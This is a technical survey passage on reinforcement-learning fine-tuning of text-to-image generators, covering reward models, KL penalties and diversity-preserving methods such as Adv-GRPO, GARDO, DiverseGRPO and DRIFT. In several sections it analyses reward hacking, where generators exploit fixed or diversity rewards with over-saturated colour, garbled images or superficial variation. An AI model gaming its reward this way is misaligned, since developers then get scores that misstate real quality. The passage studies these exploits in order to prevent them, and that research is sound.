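The untrained generator scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, and by more than adding three other rewards to HPS did in T2I-R1. Aesthetics fell only when the reward included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to a move away from exaggerated colour, which fits the pattern. It also means that a user who likes HPS's vivid style would lose some of it.

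The size of the benefit depends on the judge. EvalAlign's faithfulness score for the HPS run rose from 0.757 to 0.930. On LLM4LLM, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, the perception score for the same run rose only from 0.424 to 0.446. For HPS with the detector, the perception score barely changed, and on the 7B generator it fell slightly. All three benchmarks use models as judges, which may miss some of the same flaws as Qwen2.5-VL.

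ArtifactReward also stays fixed during training, so a generator could eventually learn to make flaws that the reward's question doesn't catch. Developers can add checks for new exploits, such as the detectors described in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), but only after someone has found each exploit.

### Adv-GRPO: retraining the reward model

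Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing reward models often give low scores to high-quality pictures. Their method, Adv-GRPO, therefore trains the reward model to score a set of good reference images above the generator's output, without requiring developers to name the flaw. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

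The generator was Stable Diffusion 3, and the reference images came from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt. In the version that starts from PickScore, training alternates between two kinds of update. First, the generator makes 16 candidates for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an ordinary GRPO update follows. The program also compares the average score of the candidates with that of the reference images. If the candidates score higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and updates the reward model to reduce

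$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\log R(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log(1-R(x))\big]$$

This raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated ones. If over-saturated colour has been raising the generator's rewards, for example, the reward model can learn to score it lower. Mao and colleagues trained only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, with a learning rate one-sixtieth of the generator's, so the reward model probably kept most of what it had learned from human choices.

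Comparing the averages can't distinguish an exploit from real improvement, because a generator that made better pictures than Qwen-Image would also trigger the correction. Mao and colleagues report that their generated images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the reward model used in training, the condition for updating it was always met.

For the lettering task, Mao and colleagues used a fixed sum of text accuracy and CLIP similarity to a reference image, because a text reader that counts wrong letters has no suitable weights to retrain. Their lettering results therefore show what reference images can contribute, but not whether updating the reward during training helps.

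### DINO features as a perceptual reward

Retraining PickScore reduced its bias but didn't remove it, so Mao and colleagues also built a reward that doesn't start from a preference model. It uses DINOv2, a vision model that learned to represent images without human labels. (The detector Grounding DINO is a different model.) DINOv2 turns an image into one vector for the whole picture, $f_{\text{global}}$, and one vector $f_j$ for each small patch. Its weights stay frozen, and a small added network $h$ learns to tell reference images from generated ones using these vectors. The reward is

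$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{global}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The first part responds mainly to content and overall structure, the second to texture and detail. The added network trains with a hinge loss, which for the whole-picture vector is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\max(0,\,1-h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\max(0,\,1+h)\big]$$

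A reference image stops contributing to this loss once its score rises above 1, and a generated image stops once its score falls below −1. The patch scores have a loss of the same form. The added network gets ten updates for each generator update so that it can keep up with changes in the generated images.

This reward doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalise a perfect picture of the wrong subject. Training on it still raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, though PickScore rose only slightly, from 21.70 to 21.90. Text accuracy and GenEval probably improved because garbled letters and merged objects are good evidence that an image isn't from Qwen-Image, so avoiding them raises the reward.

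In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX against several discriminators, and their results suggest that DINO features suit policy gradients better than reward gradients. When they sent the discriminator's gradient back into the generator, the discriminator built on DINOv3 did worst, scoring 60.65 on UniGenBench compared with 62.70 for one built on FLUX itself. With a policy gradient, the DINOv3 version scored 64.23 and the FLUX version 63.33. They suggest that a generator can exploit the DINO discriminator's gradients more easily because that model is smaller and takes no text.

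*AdvDMD* (Wang et al.) extends the approach to unfinished images. Its discriminator can score noisy images, so each denoising step gets its own reward and group-relative advantage instead of sharing those of the finished image.

### The human evaluation

Mao and colleagues asked 12 expert evaluators to compare pairs of images on aesthetics, match to the prompt and quality (including freedom from distortion). With PickScore as the starting reward, Adv-GRPO beat Flow-GRPO on quality in 70.0% of comparisons. With the lettering reward, it won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics. Although the two methods' automatic scores hardly differed, people clearly preferred Adv-GRPO, which trains the generator with reference images.

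Adv-GRPO's results are less favourable against untrained Stable Diffusion 3. The PickScore version won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but lost some image quality, and the lettering version did slightly worse on aesthetics. Only the DINO version improved on all three criteria, winning 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. It also beat Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore in 93.5% of comparisons on image quality.

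The paper gives two sizes for this study. The main text reports 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons, or 1,200 for each, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 judgements. The larger count seems more likely, because a win rate of 93.5% is possible with 1,200 judgements but not with 300. Even with 1,200 judgements, each comparison covers only 100 prompts, but the large margins are unlikely to be due to chance.

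### Comparison with KL penalties and combined rewards

KL penalties and combined rewards are simpler ways to limit reward hacking. The table shows how they performed in Mao and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3. Most methods used separate runs for PickScore and lettering. The last Flow-GRPO row shows a run that used both rewards at once.

| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
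| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reference images | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO with both rewards | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is fragile, because a large coefficient blocks learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking. But their KL run seems to be a weak test of the method. In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO runs, the penalty barely reduced PickScore or text accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' run, PickScore hardly changed from its starting value, which suggests that the coefficient was too large or the run too short.

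The combined reward may also have been poorly balanced, since the generator trained on it reached full text accuracy while its PickScore fell below the untrained generator's. Normalising each reward within the group before adding them, as DanceGRPO does, might have helped. The judgement that both alternatives also produced worse pictures is based on sample images, not on the human evaluation.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative because it tests whether Adv-GRPO's advantage comes only from using Qwen-Image's pictures as reference images. Evaluators preferred the DINO version to the fine-tuned generator more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality, so how the generator learns from the reference images matters as well as the images.

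### Does it help to keep changing the reward?

An ideal discriminator shows why a changing reward can stop an exploit. If $p_{\text{img}}$ is the distribution of reference images and $p_{\text{gen}}$ that of generated ones, the loss used for PickScore is lowest when

$$R^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{img}}(x)}{p_{\text{img}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Suppose 10% of reference images are strongly saturated, but 40% of the generator's images are. If the images are otherwise alike, a saturated image gets a reward of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, while any other image gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Training then makes saturated images less common. When their share is back to 10%, both kinds get a reward of 0.5, so training no longer favors either. HPS, by contrast, would keep rewarding saturation however common it became.

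There is also a close link to the KL penalty. If the reward is $\log\frac{R^*}{1-R^*}$, its average over generated images is exactly

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{img}})$$

so maximising it pulls the generator towards the reference images, whereas the usual penalty pulls it towards its own earlier version. Adv-GRPO only approximates this, because it uses different formulas for the reward and its discriminators learn from a limited number of images.

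Ma and colleagues ran the clearest experimental test, comparing fixed and changing rewards on the same 13,000 reference images. Google's Nano Banana Pro generated the images, one for each prompt. With a reward model trained once and then frozen, FLUX's UniGenBench score rose from 51.84 to 59.76 after 50 steps of reward-gradient training but fell to 57.97 after 400, while the training reward kept rising. With a discriminator updated throughout training, the score after 400 steps was 62.17.

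Using the discriminator alongside a frozen HPSv3 reward raised both scores when training with reward gradients: UniGenBench from 58.50 to 60.88 and HPSv3 from 12.21 to 12.94. With policy gradients, UniGenBench rose from 61.27 to 64.27 but HPSv3 fell from 12.56 to 11.75, which looks more like a trade-off between the two aims.

A changing reward didn't guarantee stable training. Ma and colleagues found that their policy-gradient version improved quickly and then collapsed after about 450 steps, while the reward-gradient version was still improving at step 2,000. They think one number per image may be too little guidance for a long run. A changing reward also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, since the same score can mean different things at step 100 and step 900.

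### The influence of the reference images

A discriminator rewards resemblance to the reference images, whatever they look like. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 took on those styles. Training with only 200 references raised the average DINO similarity between generated and reference images from 0.592 to 0.621, the same as with the full set.

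The same property is a limitation when the aim is general quality. If Qwen-Image tends to draw smooth skin or centred subjects, the discriminator rewards these features, and a candidate that lacks them for a good reason may score lower. Ma and colleagues warn that biases and harmful content in the reference images will carry over to the generator.

Training on good examples also cannot supply every missing skill. Ma and colleagues' best generator scored 52.87 for lettering on UniGenBench, up from FLUX's 32.18 but still well below Qwen-Image's 76.14. They attribute the remaining gap to pre-training.

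Matching the reference images overall also doesn't ensure variety for each prompt. Mao and colleagues' DINO discriminator scores one image at a time, without the prompt as input. If the generator makes nearly the same picture for every seed of a given prompt, the full set of generated images can still look as varied as the references because the pictures differ between prompts.

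## Loss of variety during training and ways to limit it: GARDO, DiverseGRPO and D2-Align

Reward training tends to make a generator's images for the same prompt more alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by generating 40 images for each of 40 prompts. They compared the images with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. The average squared distance between two images for the same prompt fell from 0.65 to 0.38 after GRPO training on PickScore.

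### Why a small lead in reward takes over

Suppose the images for a prompt fall into several kinds, or modes, such as portraits from the front and portraits in profile. If mode $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the images and has an average reward $\bar r_k$, the expected reward is $\sum_k w_k \bar r_k$. It is highest when all the images come from the mode with the highest average reward, even if that average is only 0.001 above the next. If two modes tie for the highest average, every split between them gives the same expected reward, so keeping both does not increase it.

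Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the process with the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing species:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A mode's share grows in proportion to its current size multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The ratio of two modes' shares therefore changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between their rewards. If two modes start with equal shares, the one with the higher reward eventually reaches 99%, though this takes ten times as long with a gap of 0.01 as with a gap of 0.1.

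Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove even this delay. If every image in one mode scores 0.51 and every image in the other 0.50, the standard deviation is $0.01\sqrt{w_1 w_2}$. Dividing by it cancels the 0.01, so the higher-scoring mode takes over as quickly as it would with a much larger gap in reward. Variation in reward within each mode weakens this effect.

GRPO can also collapse onto one mode when several are equally good. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose points on a square where the reward had four equally high peaks, and GRPO put all its probability on one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapses to the objective itself. An outcome's total influence on training is its reward times its probability, so more common outcomes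 get reinforced more. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. Generated images almost never repeat exactly, so Shekhawat and colleagues instead divide by a count of similar outcomes in the group. In the four-peak test, this gave each peak between 24% and 26% of the probability.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective favours a different distribution:

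$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is highest when $p = p^*$. For any two images,

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

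Images with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is. But if the reference model made two images equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at $\beta = 0.1$ and 22,000 times as common at $\beta = 0.01$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward, provided that there is only one such image and the reference model can produce it. A distribution concentrated on one point is called a Dirac delta.

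GRPO's normalisation makes the preference even stronger. Under the formula, at $\beta = 0.04$, a reward lead of one standard deviation would multiply an image's relative probability by about 70 billion. In practice, training stops long before the model reaches this distribution, so the remaining variety depends on the length and speed of training as well as on $\beta$.

GRPO learns from differences among candidates, but training reduces those differences. A mode that makes up 10% of the generator's images is missing from 8% of groups of 24, while one that makes up 1% is missing from 79%. When a mode is missing, neither the reward nor the penalty can act on it directly, because training calculates both only on images that the generator has made. The remaining candidates look more alike, so the near-ties that Pref-GRPO was designed to address become more common.

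### GARDO: penalising only suspicious rewards

*GARDO* aims to keep the KL penalty's protection without slowing training. It argues that only images with misleadingly high rewards need a penalty. To find them, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that each image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same share on two auxiliary models:

$$U(x) = w_{\text{train}}(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

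Suppose an image outscores 90% of the batch on lettering, but only 30% on the LAION aesthetics predictor and 40% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.9 minus the average of 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.55. The penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total. This works well when the reward comes from a text reader, because the auxiliary models can detect an ugly background that the text reader doesn't score. It may work less well for PickScore, because all three models could give high scores to the same style, and the uncertainty would then be low.

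GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a limit, or after a set number of steps. This stops the penalty from blocking further progress but weakens the protection it provides. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, $n$ rounds would produce a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(nr/\beta)$, the same as one round with a penalty $n$ times weaker.

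The third part of the method changes the advantages. It measures how unusual each image is by its distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, using features $f$ from the vision model DINOv3:

$$d_i = \min_{j\neq i}\big(1-\cos(f_i,f_j)\big), \qquad A_i' = \begin{cases} d_i A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two good images have the same advantage but nearest-neighbour distances of 0.05 and 0.25, the more unusual one gets five times as much reinforcement. A bad image gains nothing from being unusual. *GARDO* describes this as amplifying good, unusual images, but the printed formula shrinks positive advantages because it multiplies them by distances that are usually well below 1. Unless the code rescales them, training pushes the model away from bad images much more strongly than towards good ones.

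The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of GenEval training. Diversity is the average pairwise feature distance, multiplied by 100.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
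| GARDO without diversity weights | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as unpenalized GRPO and lost much less quality. The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality better but left GenEval 14 points lower. Since Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95 on GenEval with such a penalty, GARDO's main advantage here is speed. Removing the division by the standard deviation, without adding a penalty, raised diversity only from 15.60 to 15.91.

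The diversity score and the training both appear to use DINOv3 features, so the score is probably not an independent check. In *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report a separate test on FLUX that measures diversity with the older DINOv2. GARDO raised diversity from 0.211 to 0.235 after GenEval training but lowered it slightly, from 0.214 to 0.209, after PickScore training. This fits the concern that the auxiliary models are less useful when the training reward resembles them.

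More exploration may also help generators learn new skills. *GARDO* reports an experiment that trained generators to draw one to nine objects and then asked them for ten. The generator trained with GARDO drew ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty, 9% for GRPO with a penalty of 0.04, and 1% for the original generator.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for rare kinds of image

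Liu, Huang and colleagues reward an image for belonging to a small cluster. They measure DreamSim distances between all candidates for a prompt and use spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into closely connected parts. An image in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ candidates receives

$$R_i = Q_i + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

where $Q_i$ is its quality score and $\lambda$ is 0.7. If 24 candidates form clusters of 16, 6 and 2, the square roots are 1.22, 2.00 and 3.46.

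Since $n_k/N$ estimates a mode's share $w_k$, the bonus is roughly $\lambda/\sqrt{w_k}$, which grows without limit as the share shrinks. Adding it to the replicator equation gives a stable mixture instead of a single surviving mode. For example, two modes whose quality differs by 0.7 settle at shares of 78% and 22%. However, a mode has to appear in a group to receive its bonus.

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the quality scores. The paper's average PickScores all lie between 0.84 and 0.89, so if $Q_i$ were the raw score, the bonus would determine almost every advantage. Quality did not decline in the experiments, so the program presumably rescales the scores first.

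*DiverseGRPO* also moves the regularisation to the early denoising steps. In Liu, Huang and colleagues' tests, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The KL penalty is weakest there, because its formula divides by the variance of the noise. They replace it with half the squared distance between the two models' predicted means,

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \tfrac12\,\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

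and apply this only to the first four steps. It is half the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. With Flow-GRPO's noise formula and equal steps, $\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the difference in velocity times a constant, so all four steps count equally. The later steps have no regularisation, which leaves colour and texture free to follow the reward, including its flaws.

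On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore, DiverseGRPO had a DreamSim diversity of 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO. On FLUX, the figures were 0.158 and 0.138. DiverseGRPO's quality metrics were equal or slightly higher in both cases. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty, the usual remedy for loss of variety, out of the Flow-GRPO runs because it slowed training, so these results don't show whether DiverseGRPO works better than that penalty.

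### Beyond the Dirac Delta: diversity as a shaped reward

Liu, Li and colleagues' method, DRIFT, measures a candidate's diversity $d(x_0^i)$ as its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. They worried that simply adding this to the reward would change which generator is optimal. They therefore used potential-based shaping, a method from reinforcement learning that rewards the change in a quantity from one state to the next:

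$$F = \gamma\,d(s') - d(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. They prove that adding $\lambda F$ to the reward, for any constant $\lambda$, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that $d$ depends only on the state. The new optimal value of an action in state $s$ is the old one minus $\lambda d(s)$. This term is the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change.

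The theorem doesn't apply to the bonus used in training. Over a whole sampling path, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\gamma^T d(x_0) - d(x_T)$. Liu, Li and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero, which leaves $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, an ordinary bonus for the diversity of the finished image. Suppose two images have rewards of 1.00 and 0.95 and diversities of 0.1 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, their totals are 1.01 and 1.03, so the image with the lower reward ranks higher. For the theorem to hold when sampling ends, $d$ would have to be zero at the finished image, and then the bonus would disappear. The diversity of an image also depends on the other candidates, so it isn't a function of the image's own state. The bonus may still be useful, because one that left the optimum unchanged would also leave the Dirac delta as the optimum when there is no KL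 penalty.

DRIFT caps the diversity reward because broken images can be very different from the others. It normalises quality and diversity separately, then adds the two resulting advantages. It also adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, mostly in the early steps. This training noise improved diversity by 3% to 15% at equal reward, depending on the measure, while adding noise only at test time had no clear effect.

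DRIFT generates twice as many candidates as it needs and trains on a visually similar half. Liu, Li and colleagues compare what they call reward-concentrated and reward-contrasted groups, but they select both by visual distance, not by reward. Their result therefore doesn't show that a wide spread of rewards is harmful, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Pro-GRPO and ExploreNet, which did better with a wide spread.

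The table shows their PickScore results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward is PickScore rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the original generator's range of images that the trained generator still covers.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 |
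| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.14 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.17 |

DRIFT avoided about a third of GRPO's loss in DreamSim diversity, GARDO and DiverseGRPO about a quarter, and the KL penalty less than a tenth. DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, which may favor it on that measure, but it also scores highest among the trained generators on the CLIP measure and on recall. The low recall figures somewhat overstate the loss of variety, because a deliberate change of style also lowers recall by moving images away from the original range.

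### D2-Align: correcting the reward model's taste

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to bias in the reward model. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 gave high scores to glossy images even when the prompt asked for a minimalist style. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered such an image's score. Their method, D2-Align, learns a general correction of this kind.

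HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's vector $e$. D2-Align keeps the reward model frozen, learns one vector $b$, and replaces $e$ with

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \frac{e \pm b}{\|e \pm b\|}$$

where $\omega$ is 1.5. For a small $b$, this is approximately $e + 2b$, so the correction shifts every prompt in the same direction. It can offset a general liking for gloss but not a bias that changes from prompt to prompt.

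The program learns $b$ by maximising the corrected score of images from the untrained generator. It then freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward, using the reward's gradient instead of GRPO. The first stage raises the scores of images the generator already makes, without explicitly identifying a bias, so the correction may work partly by keeping the generator near its starting point, as a KL penalty does.

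Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. Its 3,200 prompts are divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. Because the prompts specify attributes, such as "low key" for a photograph, the benchmark tests whether a generator can still produce a wide range of pictures on request. It does not measure within-input diversity, so a generator that made the same picture for a given prompt from every seed could still score well.

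These are some of the results for FLUX:

| Training | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Faces (lower is better) | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
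| D2-Align on HPS-v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

D2-Align raised the HPS score less than the two methods trained on HPS-v2.1 alone, which could explain some of its greater variety. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because their HPS and GenEval scores are identical. D2-Align is still ahead there on all four measures of variety. However, the two runs also differ in training method, so the gain may not come entirely from the corrected reward.

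### Why a bonus for the whole group disappears

Variety belongs to a set of images, so it might seem natural to score the whole group and give every candidate the same bonus $B$. In GRPO, this has no effect:

$$(r_i + B) - \text{mean}(r + B) = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

GRPO never compares one group with another, so a difference in bonus between a varied group and a group of copies has no effect. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive factor also has no effect if the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. DDPO's running average for each prompt would preserve some of the signal because it compares new images with earlier ones, but all the images in a varied group, including the near-copies, would get equal credit.

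A set-level score therefore has to be divided among the images. One way is to remove each image in turn and see how much the score changes. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, do this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a vision model:

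$$r_j^{\text{dist}} = \text{FID}(\text{without image } j) - \text{FID}(\text{with image } j)$$

A lower FID means a closer match, so an image gets a positive reward if removing it would make the match worse. Baran and colleagues use a moving average of the generated images' statistics to limit the influence of a few outliers in one batch.

They combined this reward with CLIP and HPSv2 and trained LlamaGen, a family of models that generate images of named object classes as sequences of tokens. FID improved for all three sizes, for example from 4.64 to 3.83 for the middle size. Recall, which here measures coverage of real images, stayed the same for the two larger models and fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for the smallest. The distribution-level reward thus mostly prevented a loss of coverage but didn't increase it. To save computation, it compares only the mean and spread of each feature, so a generator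 could match these and still miss many kinds of image.

### MultiMaxPO: the best image on each axis

Sometimes developers know which kinds of variety they want. In July 2026, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced MultiMaxPO, which scores each image on several axes, such as how red, green or blue it is. For a set of $k$ images, it takes the best score on each axis and adds these up:

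$$G_k = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d \max_{i\le k} r_d(x_i)$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of axis $d$. The order of operations matters. Adding up each image's scores before choosing the best image would favour one picture that did fairly well on everything. Taking the maximum first allows a red picture and a blue picture to contribute separately.

Onoda and colleagues prove what this objective favours when every image belongs to exactly one mode. If mode $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected score is

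$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_d w_d\big(1-(1-q_d)^k\big)$$

With equal weights and $k > 1$, the score is highest only when every mode has an equal share. For example, with two modes and $k = 5$, a 90:10 split scores 1.41 and an even split scores 1.94. With $k = 1$, every distribution scores the same, so judging images one at a time does not reward covering more modes.

In the simplest version, an image's credit on an axis is its lead over the best other image:

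$$A_i^d = \max\Big(0,\; r_d(x_i) - \max_{j\ne i} r_d(x_j)\Big)$$

If the reddest image scores 0.8 and the next 0.6, the reddest gets its lead of 0.2 and the others get nothing for red. The full method averages these leads over many subsets of the candidates, subtracts a baseline, and normalises each axis before adding the results together.

In a test with seven colour axes, the average of the best scores in sets of 12 images rose from 0.236 to 0.370. Ordinary GRPO on the same colours gave 0.227. Onoda and colleagues also used the method to balance how often five perceived racial categories appeared in pictures of people at work. Their balance score is 1 when all categories are equally common. When FairFace, a classifier not used in training, labelled the images, the score rose from 0.494 to 0.771 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with no loss in PickScore. An existing method that credits images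 by counting categories reached 0.561.

Coverage for individual prompts improved less. All five categories appeared in 19% of sets of 16 images, compared with 9% before training. If every image were equally likely to fall into each category, all five would appear in 86% of sets. Much of the better overall balance therefore came from differences between prompts. MultiMaxPO also needs a measurable score for every mode, and it can't reinforce a mode that never appears among the candidates.

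### Uni-TMPO: matching probabilities to rewards

Ma, Li and colleagues' method, Uni-TMPO, published in September 2026, replaces reward maximisation with a target distribution. It standardises the rewards in a group to get $\tilde R_i$, converts them into target shares $q_i$, and compares these with shares $p_i$ calculated from the probabilities of the sampling paths:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\kappa\tilde R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa\tilde R_j)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

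Here $s_i$ is the log-probability of the random steps that led to image $i$, and a larger $\kappa$ favours the best images more strongly. Training minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, whose gradient is $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\nabla_\theta s_i$. It skips groups whose images all have the same reward.

With $\kappa = 1$, standardised rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 give targets of 4%, 10%, 25% and 61%. If all four images currently have a share of 25%, training makes the best image more likely and the two worst less likely, and barely changes the second-best. When $p$ equals $q$, the update is zero, whereas GRPO keeps updating the model as long as the rewards differ.

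There is a problem with using path probabilities to detect a loss of variety. If the noise strength at each step is fixed, as in Flow-GRPO, a newly sampled path has

$$s_i = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\sum_t \|z_{i,t}\|^2$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the random noise drawn at step $t$. This depends on how large the random draws happened to be, not on how many similar pictures the generator makes. The first update from each batch would therefore behave, on average, like a policy gradient that uses $q_i$ as the reward. Some of Uni-TMPO's benefit may come from these weights or from its sampler, which splits shared paths into 27 candidates, early in the denoising process at first and later as training proceeds.

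On FLUX trained with PickScore, Uni-TMPO still outperformed Flow-GRPO, with a PickScore of 24.30 against 24.23 and a DINOv2 diversity of 0.258 against 0.212. Its iterations took 68 seconds each, compared with 109 for Flow-GRPO. The untrained generator's diversity was 0.214, so Flow-GRPO lost almost no variety by this measure. How much variety is lost evidently depends on the generator, the length of training and the features used to measure it.

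### Can generators exploit the diversity measures?

The diversity rewards differ in how well they handle broken images. Suppose 23 candidates are at a distance of 0.1 from one another, and the 24th is a garbled picture at a distance of 0.8 from all of them. DiverseGRPO would probably put the garbled picture in its own cluster and give it a bonus of 3.43, compared with 0.72 for the others, so its quality score has to be low enough to cancel the difference. Before any cap, DRIFT would give it a diversity advantage of 4.80, the highest possible in a group of 24. GARDO gives it eight times the weight of the others, but only if its reward is above average. This condition is a strong safeguard when the reward measures overall quality, but a weak one when the reward comes from a text reader, because a ruined picture with a legible sign still gets full marks.

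Objectives with named axes or reference images have different weaknesses. A flat red rectangle would score well on MultiMaxPO's red axis, so Onoda and colleagues multiply each colour score by PickScore. In the experiments on people's appearance, the balance score from the reward model kept rising as $k$ increased, while scores from two other models levelled off at about $k = 5$. This may be an early sign of reward hacking. The FID reward penalises garbled images if they move the statistics of the generated images away from those of real photographs, but it also discourages good images of kinds that are rare in the reference set.

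A generator could also score well on a diversity measure with clean images by varying whatever is easiest to change. If different backgrounds produce large distances in DreamSim or DINOv3, it can draw the same face against a new background each time. DRIFT's results on CLIP diversity are some evidence against this, because training did not use that measure, but similar vision models may respond to the same superficial changes. Asking people whether the faces, poses and compositions differ would be a more direct test.

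## What training adds to choosing the best of many samples: Flow-GRPO skill by skill

A developer can use a reward without training on it by sampling several images from the original generator, scoring them and keeping the best. This method, called best-of-$k$ selection, multiplies the compute needed for every picture by about $k$, while training takes a lot of compute once and adds none per picture afterwards.

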